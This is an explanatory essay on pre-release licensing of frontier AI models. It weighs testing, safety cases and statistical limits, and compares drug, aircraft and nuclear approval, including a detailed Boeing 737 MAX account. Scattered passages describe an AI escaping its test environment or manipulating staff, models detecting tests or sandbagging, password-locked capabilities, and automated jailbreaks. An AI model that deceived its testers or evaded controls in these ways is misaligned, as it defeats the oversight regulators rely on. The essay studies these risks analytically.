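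Both sides can cite the events of June 2026, when the government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 but not on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sexton argues that the two models had similar capabilities, but his evidence is a comparison of how well they write code, which doesn't establish that they were equally dangerous. The public record does not show whether officials were punishing Anthropic. But they acted through export controls, without any approval law, so rejecting such a law would not by itself stop a government from favouring or punishing a developer.

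Supporters think legal limits would make abuse harder. Anthropic suggests the agency should hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standard, and developers should be able to challenge its decisions quickly in court. These limits would help most against an openly unfair refusal and less against an official who keeps asking for one more test, because a company can lose its lead over a rival before a judge hears the case.

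### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Even an honest and efficient agency could regulate the wrong thing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should apply to large AI developers rather than to models with particular technical features. As an example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

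SB 1047, a California bill, illustrates the problem with using training compute to decide which models to regulate. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the threshold, but it was better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Both models also gave better answers when they had more computing time to work on a question. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on how people run it, which a regulator cannot learn from the amount of computing used in training.

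Approving models one at a time can miss some dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, one that can carry out complicated tasks but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. A regulator might reasonably approve each one separately, yet someone who used them together could cause serious harm. No test of a finished model would reveal the risk that a foreign government might steal a secret training method, or that an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems.

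Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. An AI developer likewise keeps changing a model's safeguards, tools and monitoring after release. They suggest that developers could report at regular intervals on new abilities and dangers across all their models, and report major decisions between those dates. The law would then not have to define when an altered model becomes a new one.

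This is a strong argument against relying on a computing threshold, but a weaker one against approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach is compatible with anything from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. A legislature could use spending to decide which developers to regulate and still require approval for each important release. It would then have to decide which releases and changes are important enough to need approval, which involves much of the same difficulty as defining a new model.

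Regulating only the largest developers would also leave a gap if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models from smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They expect the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks, and they recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient to attacks from any model.

They also give a reason to be careful about using dangerous abilities to decide who is regulated. If a developer comes under strict rules only after it discovers such an ability, it has an incentive not to look. Requiring the same tests of every large developer weakens that incentive, though a company could still run them without trying hard to find dangerous abilities.

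### Danger before release

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) argues that approval before release may be too weak. Under a common type of proposal, he writes, a company builds an AI system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. That order makes sense for cars, because a faulty brake line does not endanger the public until the car is on the road. But an advanced AI system might escape its test environment by exploiting a software flaw or manipulating a member of staff, and cause harm before anyone applies for approval. He also argues that tests cannot reliably show how a finished system will behave.

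Korzekwa's examples from real systems are modest. In one, a program playing a video game found a bug that let it collect a huge number of points. Such cases show that AI systems can find solutions their developers did not intend, but not how likely a catastrophic escape is. Korzekwa accepts that product-style rules may be useful as part of a wider policy.

Some reasons to regulate internal deployment apply even if no system escapes. Thieves can steal a model's weights before its release. A developer could also keep a powerful model for itself, for instance to trade on financial markets, and a rule that covered only public release would never apply to that model.

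Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments might license development as well as deployment. A developer might have to protect its models against theft and assess the risks before starting a new training run. They point to two US precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate for test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous biological agents must register with the government and accept inspections.

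Earlier control would make the objections about delay and political power more serious, because officials could interrupt research as well as sales. It could also hinder safety work, because developers often need to run a model internally to find out whether it is dangerous. A ban on all internal use before approval would prevent some of the tests on which approval depends. A more workable rule might allow testing under tight security but require approval before the developer uses the model for important work inside the company. Anthropic's framework does not require such approval, but it does require public risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those the company offers to customers.

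### Published rules or no gate at all

Critics of the US government's actions in 2026 agree more about what went wrong than about what should replace them. The Cato Institute calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" but considers the informal system worse than formal licensing. Under a licensing statute, officials would have to give public reasons tied to specific risks, and companies could appeal. Cato wants Congress to create a process that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do, but it does not say whether that process should include approval before release.

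Others would accept such a requirement if Congress designed it properly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026) accepts that licensing may be necessary, but criticises the order against Anthropic because officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Mowshowitz favours a formal system only for the biggest models from leading developers, with procedures that are hard to abuse. When the order took its models offline, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

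Castro would give CAISI more money, keep its testing cooperative and develop safeguards for specific risks, rather than improve the process for approving models before release. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, also opposed the restrictions of June 2026, warning that they departed from the pro-innovation strategy Trump had announced a year earlier.

A statute with a clear standard, a deadline and a right of appeal would address many of the complaints about 2026. It would help investors such as Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". It would not stop Americans from downloading foreign models, and even a prompt review would delay some safe models. The statute would control internal use only if legislators wrote that into the law.

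Publishing the rules would also create a problem. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that developers might try to "game" the benchmarks. A regulator would have to tell developers what they must prove but keep enough test questions secret that a model could not pass simply because its developer had trained it on the answers.

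## Can tests justify an approval?

Before signing an approval, a regulator would need to know which system it was approving, what skilled users could get that system to do, how often its safeguards fail and how much harm the failures could cause. Keeping test questions secret helps with only part of this, because secrecy doesn't show whether the tests covered the right dangers.

### What approval regulation depends on

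In a preliminary draft of an essay from January 2024, Carpenter examines the conditions that make approval feasible for medicines. He finds that frontier AI fits several of them badly, although he does not claim that approval could never work.

The first condition is an identifiable product. Drug trials produce useful statistics because officials can combine results from thousands of patients who take the same molecule. A frontier model keeps changing after release, so results combined from several versions may not describe any of them. Carpenter suggests a standard set of evaluations for a standard set of models, with the regulator adapting the evaluations to new variants.

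He also considers the reply that AI testers look for weak points, much as bank supervisors do in stress tests, and so don't need a large uniform sample. But he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a firm releases a product. Someone would also have to work out which results should lead to a refusal.

Approval also requires an identifiable firm, and of the conditions for approval, this is the one frontier AI comes closest to meeting. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and all five leading US developers already have testing agreements with CAISI. Everyone else is harder to track, because small organisations can cheaply alter a model once they have its weights, and a huge number of businesses may deploy it. Most powerful drugs reach patients through licensed prescribers, but no comparable profession controls how AI models reach users.

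The regulator must also be able to observe experiments. The FDA knows about a clinical trial because a drug needs official investigational status before researchers can give it to people. An AI developer can test a model on its own servers and leave a bad result out of its application. Carpenter suggests that regulators could detect large training runs from the computing power and energy they use, but a short evaluation uses much less of both. Even drug regulators struggle to enforce promises to do follow-up research. Carpenter cites a finding that companies were late with more than seven in ten of the follow-up commitments and reports attached to new drugs approved between 2013 and 2016.

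The hardest condition to meet concerns adverse events, the harmful things that could happen. A regulator needs to be able to list them and estimate their probabilities. Carpenter illustrates this with a simple model from insurance:

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events up to time t, each Y is the harm from one event, and X(t) is the total harm. To estimate the total, a regulator needs to know how often events happen and how bad they tend to be. Doctors have decades of records on both for liver damage from drugs, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by frontier models.

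Economists call it "Knightian uncertainty" when people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Frontier AI may be worse, because the list may also be incomplete. Carpenter warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that could happen. He proposes "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems write detailed accounts of harms that have not yet occurred, much like war games. This could lengthen the list but wouldn't supply the probabilities. He adds that a regulator should not impose the strictest possible rule merely because someone has imagined a world-ending scenario.

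Tests give better evidence about some risks than others. Testers can count the software flaws a model finds and the working attacks it writes, and past cyberattacks give some idea of the cost. They have much less to count when the risk is losing control of an AI system. A regulator could therefore have good evidence about one danger from a model and almost none about another.

### From a training plan to a deployment card

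*Certified Safe* tries to design a workable procedure despite these difficulties. It adapts the FAA's process for new aircraft and gives the decisions to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration.

A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would apply for a training authorisation. It would describe the model's design and data, the computing power for each stage, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It would also have to predict the model's abilities at several points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction.

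These predictions would show the regulator whether the developer understood what it was building. If an intermediate version fell outside the margin, the developer would have to revise its later predictions and might need stronger security. The regulator could pause the run in an extreme case, such as a model that matched the best in the world after only a third of its training.

The regulator and the developer would agree on the requirements for release while the model was still being trained. The regulator would take the lead on the "certification basis", a list of everything the model must satisfy, and the developer would take the lead on a plan of experiments to test each item. *Certified Safe* calls for specific, demonstrable requirements and a comprehensive list.

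Those aims conflict. An aircraft rule can require emergency lighting to work for at least ten minutes after a landing, and an AI rule might similarly set a maximum rate of biased answers on a named benchmark. But a model could meet hundreds of precise requirements and still be dangerous in a way that none of them covered. *Certified Safe* lists this among its "deep" challenges and suggests that early lists of requirements could rely more on general principles.

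The developer would then run the experiments. Testers would have to draw out the model's worst behaviour, using any method available to real users. If the developer planned to publish the weights, for example, testers would need to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, because users could do the same. Officials would watch some experiments, repeat others without telling the developer in advance which ones, and add private tests. They would have full access to the model's inner workings.

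A board of officials and independent experts would check the evidence for each requirement before considering the system as a whole. If the model fell short, the developer could supply more evidence, change the model or ask for a narrower release. Changing the model would mean repeating a large sample of the tests, but a narrower release might be quicker.

If the board was satisfied, the regulator would issue the deployment card, and any use outside the card's terms would be illegal. The card could require monitoring, emergency shutdown procedures or security at particular sites. After release, the developer would report incidents, accept inspections and notify the regulator of any further training done to correct a fault. The developer and the regulator would also periodically repeat the evaluations, using the latest methods for drawing out a model's capabilities.

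One weakness is that the developer might deploy a different model from the one the board examined, or secretly use an unapproved copy inside the company. Researchers have also shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model so that it looks less capable until someone enters the password. *Certified Safe* discusses checks on the computing hardware and protection for whistleblowers, but does not present the problem as solved.

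The pace of releases has also changed since the proposal appeared in August 2024. Each developer then released a new generation of models every one or two years, according to the proposal. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July and its successor in September. Under the proposed procedure, the board might still be checking one model when the next application arrived.

### Safety cases and adversaries

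Some requirements, such as "the model will not materially help a terrorist build a biological weapon," are too broad for a single experiment to verify. The developer would have to explain why many separate results together justify the conclusion, and it could do so in a safety case.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective that defines "safe enough", an argument for why the system meets it, evidence for each step of the argument, and a scope that sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. A reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the case gives a convincing reason to think otherwise, which is also the default under approval regulation.

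Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The safety objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the model's abilities exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only to show what a safety case looks like and do not claim that it would be sound.

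Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. The developer must argue instead that its safeguards work or that the model will not use the ability to cause a catastrophe, and both claims are harder to support. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. They also report a criticism from other industries that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

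A safety case for a frontier model also has to account for adversaries. A criminal trying to misuse the model might study the safety case to find its weakest step, and some researchers worry that a future model could behave well under test in order to be released. Aircraft engineers mostly worry about worn parts, bad weather and unexpected interactions between systems, rather than deliberate attempts to defeat the safety case. Computer security has methods for writing safety cases against intelligent opponents, but they are experimental.

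This objection does not rule out safety cases, but it means that a case for a frontier model should state how skilled the assumed attackers are, how much time and money they have, and whether the argument still works if the model is trying to deceive its testers. If the developer can't answer the last question, the regulator at least knows that approving the model means assuming it isn't trying to deceive them.

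### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers try n times to get a harmful answer from a model and never get one. If each attempt independently has probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three".

If 3,000 test attempts produce no harmful answers, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but they cannot claim a lower limit at that confidence level. At a rate just under 0.1%, a million similar requests from users would produce nearly 1,000 harmful answers. To support a limit of one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts with no harmful answers.

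Testing alone could never establish the objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which is an annual probability of disaster below one in ten million. By the same arithmetic, an observer would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster to be 95% confident that the objective was met. A developer can justify a probability that low only with an argument about how disasters happen.

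Attackers make even the 0.1% figure unreliable. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that the test requests resemble those the model will receive in use. But an attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next request. Carpenter cites a 2023 experiment in which one language model automatically attacked another and often got past its safeguards in fewer than 20 attempts. Once a technique works, the attacker can repeat and publish it, so a model that failed in none of 3,000 tests could fail almost every time someone used that technique. Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards after government testing.

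A regulator could learn more by recording how much work a successful attack takes. "Ten specialists with full access found no general bypass in 500 hours" is a limited claim, but it describes the threat better than the percentage of prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

As a second example, suppose a test classifies models as either dangerous or safe enough. Suppose also that 2% of models are dangerous, and that the test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. For 10,000 models, the results would be as follows.

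| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe enough models | Total | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 | About 27% |
| Passed | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 | About 0.2% |

Although the test is fairly accurate, nearly three-quarters of the models it flags are safe enough, because safe models greatly outnumber dangerous ones. If the regulator refused every flagged model, most of the models it refused would be safe. A single flag therefore justifies investigating a model, but is only weak grounds for refusing it. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 87% of the models that failed both would be dangerous.

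The estimate that only 0.2% of models that pass are dangerous assumes that just 2% of all models are dangerous. If the true share were 20%, about 2.6% of the models that passed would be dangerous, roughly twelve times the original estimate. No regulator knows the true share for frontier models, or has the large collection of known dangerous models it would need to measure how many the test catches.

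### The limits of current evaluations

Tests can also become too easy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours. If a law had set a limit of 40 hours, this test could not have shown whether the model exceeded it.

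METR can write longer tasks, but these take more time to build and run, and developers keep improving their models in the meantime. *Certified Safe* observes that models outgrow virtually all frontier AI benchmarks within a few years. If a regulator wrote a particular benchmark into its rules, every applicant might soon get nearly full marks.

Another problem is that models sometimes recognise a test. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly reasoned about whether it was being tested 29% of the time. This weakens the inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour in use, although it doesn't prove that Mythos behaved better because it suspected a test. Regulators saw that inference fail with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model might learn to tell tests from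 ordinary use without anyone intending it.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, or examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has detected the test. They can also measure what a model can do instead of how it behaves, but this helps less if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call "sandbagging".

Even an accurate test result can go out of date after release, because people build new tools around a model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Both scores came out on the same day, so they do not measure improvement over time, and solving puzzles isn't dangerous. But if someone had invented the better software three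 months after an approval, the approved model would have gained that much ability without any change to its weights.

The allowance for future improvements in a safety case is meant for this situation, but it works only if the developer can predict roughly how much new tools will add. *Certified Safe* gives an example of how hard that can be. When researchers found that asking models to reason step by step improved their answers, all sufficiently capable models improved at once, and forecasters suddenly had to revise their predictions.

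### Does testing need a theory of how the model works?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are symptoms of a deeper problem. In the paper's view, product tests work elsewhere because a causal theory connects the test to later use. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, physics gives engineers good reason to expect that it will also do so at 30 km/h, so they don't need to crash a car at every speed.

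Deep learning, the method behind all current frontier models, has no such theory. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until they capture patterns that predict the training data, and researchers usually can't say which patterns produced a given answer. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing any sentence with that word. It would then give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked for them without saying "help".

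Mathematical proof is not a practical substitute for testing. Nobody has found an efficient general way to prove even that a language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators "cannot be certain about" deep learning "to any extent".

That conclusion goes too far. Stanovsky and colleagues concede that approved drugs sometimes have side effects nobody can explain, and that regulators work with the best theory available, however incomplete. A clinical trial can also show that a drug helps patients before anyone understands how. The trial needs patients similar to those who will later take the drug. Similarly, a random sample of ordinary requests can support a reasonable estimate of how a model will answer other ordinary requests. A larger and more varied test would also easily reveal the toy's shortcut, although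 other shortcuts might remain.

Their argument is much stronger where future use differs from the test. An attacker looks for unusual requests, and a new tool can put the model in situations that no tester tried. A good causal theory would help officials predict what happens in these cases. The FAA, for instance, limits the expected casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, and engineers can use what they know about debris, toxic gas and explosions to calculate whether a launch meets that limit. *Certified Safe* considers it unreasonable to expect similar precision for frontier AI.

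Stanovsky and colleagues would respond by regulating uses. They want a human to oversee and answer for every high-risk use of deep learning, however well the model performs on benchmarks. This could work in a hospital, where the law can require a doctor to check the model's advice. It offers little protection against a criminal who uses the same model to attack the hospital's computers, because the criminal would be the one overseeing it.

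### What a regulator could truthfully sign

Test results can support a finding that a model has a dangerous ability more firmly than a finding that it lacks one. A model that writes one working attack on a web browser has shown that it can, but a model that fails 3,000 times might still succeed with a better prompt or a new tool. To justify refusing approval, however, a regulator would also need to show that the model adds to the existing danger. If, as Anthropic reported, weaker models could do what had alarmed officials about Fable 5, withholding it would have achieved little.

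An approval would be easiest to defend if it recorded what testers did and the limits of their results. For example, a regulator could state that a named version of a model, with specified safeguards and tools, had passed a list of tests, and that a team of a stated size had found no general way to bypass the safeguards in a stated number of hours. It could also state that the finding would lapse after a major change to the model or on a fixed date. Other experts could check each part. If someone later found a bypass, the statement would still be true, but the regulator would have to reconsider the approval.

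The available tests cannot show that the model is safe, that nobody can misuse it, or that the annual chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million, so the regulator could not defend those claims. It would also struggle to defend "safe enough" unless the law specified how much risk is acceptable, because experiments can be used to estimate a risk but not to decide whether the public should bear it. A legislature could settle that by defining the standard in terms of tests, safeguards and assumed attackers. If the statute only required officials to certify that a model was safe, they would have to refuse every application or sign a statement they could not support.

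## What do drug, aircraft and nuclear licensing show?

Drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators approve products without promising that they can do no harm. The FDA decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. The FAA decides whether an aircraft design complies with its rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, looks for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public.

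| | New drugs | New aircraft types | Nuclear power reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency approves | One drug, for the uses on its label | A design, then the factory and each finished aircraft | A reactor at a named site, run by a named company |
| Who produces the evidence | The company, through trials | The manufacturer, whose own employees also make many findings for the FAA | The applicant, through a safety analysis that NRC staff review |
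| How long review takes | A goal of 8 or 12 months from submission, after years of trials | Five to nine years, or three to five for a changed design | About four years for the Vogtle reactors in Georgia; a 2025 order sets a limit of 18 months |
| After approval | Reports of side effects, further trials, new warnings, withdrawal | Reports of faults, compulsory repairs, grounding | Inspectors based at the site, shutdown orders |
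| Who pays for accidents | Mainly the company, under injury law | Airlines, manufacturers and their insurers | The site's insurer, then all reactor operators, up to a cap |
| A notable failure | Vioxx | Boeing 737 MAX | Davis-Besse |

### Drugs

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, in a poisonous liquid used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company had checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity, and that more than 100 people died. No law forbade the sale of an untested drug, so the FDA seized the bottles for mislabelling, because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. In June 2026, officials who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn similarly had to rely on export-control law.

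The 1938 law required evidence of safety but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

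*Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the United States, although the FDA never approved the drug. The firm had given it to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients, which the law allowed with little supervision. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA control over human trials, required proof that a drug works, extended the review period to 180 days and ended automatic approval. An AI law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap for limited previews and internal use.

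Today a company starts with laboratory and animal tests, then tells the FDA that it wants to test the drug on people. Human trials may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, so even this regime uses non-objection at an early stage. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity and a tolerable dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase II trials involve up to several hundred patients, and Phase III trials typically involve 300 to 3,000. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs get through Phase I, a third of those get through Phase II, and 25% to 30% of those get through Phase III. Most candidates therefore fail before officials decide whether to approve them.

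The company then submits its trial results, manufacturing data and proposed label, and pays a fee, which was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. FDA scientists can reanalyse the data on individual patients instead of relying on the company's summary. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the agency spends 60 days checking that each application is complete, then aims to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or within six for drugs that could greatly improve treatment. In 2025 it also began a voucher scheme to give some companies a decision in one to two months. Even if the FDA misses its goal, the drug stays off the market until the agency approves it.

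After approval, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can demand more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug. These rules matter because even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be nearly one in 1,000, by the rule of three.

A common harm can also be hard to spot. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are so frequent that individual doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Courts protect the makers of some approved products,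 but FDA approval did not prevent Vioxx patients from suing, and Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the US claims.

Phased drug trials resemble the staged release of a model, since both limit the number of people exposed while evidence accumulates. However, a trial volunteer agrees to take the drug and bears most of the risk. When selected customers try a new model, they may put strangers at risk, for example by using it to attack their computers.

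Carpenter points out that drug companies make more money from new products than old ones, so even a very profitable company has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. This should work well for AI, where developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs, which would give a regulator even more leverage. Frequent releases would also give officials more opportunities for the favouritism and retaliation that Castro fears. Carpenter adds that regulators usually want more evidence than companies would choose to collect, so approval leads to more experiments. That could be useful for AI, where evidence about safeguards would help people other than the applicant.

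Drug licensing assumes a stable product, which fits frontier models badly because developers keep changing them. The FDA has begun to deal with this problem in medical devices that contain AI. The maker can submit a plan that describes future changes to the software and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan could cover routine updates to a frontier model, but not a change that nobody had anticipated, such as an outsider's new technique for getting past the safeguards.

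### Aircraft and delegated certification

A manufacturer needs an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, in addition to type and production certification. It can change an existing design under an amended type certificate, for which the regulator mainly reviews the changes.

Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees judge on its behalf whether parts of the design comply with FAA rules. The manufacturer continues to pay and promote these employees. The arrangement gives the FAA access to specialists it could not easily hire. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, World of Aviation reports, citing a government audit.

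### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX as an amended version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing had fitted larger engines, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. To compensate, the company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A faulty reading from that sensor could make the software push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

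The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. It traces several decisions to Boeing's wish to avoid the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might bring more certification work and training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this employee told the agency.

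In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result. Four of the FAA's representatives inside the company knew about it, but the committee found no sign that any of them passed it on.

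In 2015 another representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS act on false data. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about the software activating repeatedly. Boeing kept the single sensor, and the FAA did not hear about the 2016 concerns.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the redesign's approval. The Transportation Department's inspector general had reported in a June 2020 timeline that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the redesign, but that key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training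 said they did not.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had told the crew which switches to use. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. That December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted, and kept it grounded until November 2020.

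Official investigators disagreed more about how to judge the certification process than about what had happened. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the process did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The House committee was harsher, arguing that the rules themselves were defective if an aircraft could comply with them and crash twice in five months.

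The committee also blamed FAA managers, who had sometimes overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing. In an FAA staff survey, 49% of respondents did not believe that anyone would address safety concerns. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's representatives, 39% reported "undue pressure". Criticism came from both parties. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under Republican control, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests during the later recertification and that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

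### What Boeing, its staff and the FAA faced

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving its regulator, not with causing the deaths. According to the Justice Department (2021), two of the company's technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that helps to set pilot training. Boeing admitted responsibility and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if it kept certain promises. It also agreed to pay $2.5 billion. JD Supra (2021) reports that this included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

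In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2025 the department instead agreed not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing promised $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and could choose its own compliance consultant.

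O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but that he had no authority to reject it, according to The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026).

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the families' appeal on 31 March 2026. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. It also held that the families could no longer challenge the 2021 agreement, because Boeing's breach had already ended it. The same court had told them in 2023 that a challenge was premature, as their lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The court then refused to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear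 DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026), and Boeing was never convicted.

No one who worked at Boeing was convicted over the 737 MAX. Prosecutors charged one person, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him of every charge in March 2022, according to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. Muilenburg later paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million to settle claims that they had misled investors about the aircraft's safety.

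The families received money from several sources. The 2025 agreement created a second fund of $444.5 million, which gives each victim's estate an equal share of about $1.28 million, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. Individual lawsuits could produce far more. In August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

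Another jury, in Chicago, awarded nearly $50 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24. Her mother says in Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme* that Boeing had accepted liability, so the trial dealt only with the amount. FAA approval did not spare Boeing from paying, but by conceding liability the company avoided a trial over who inside it had made the fatal decisions.

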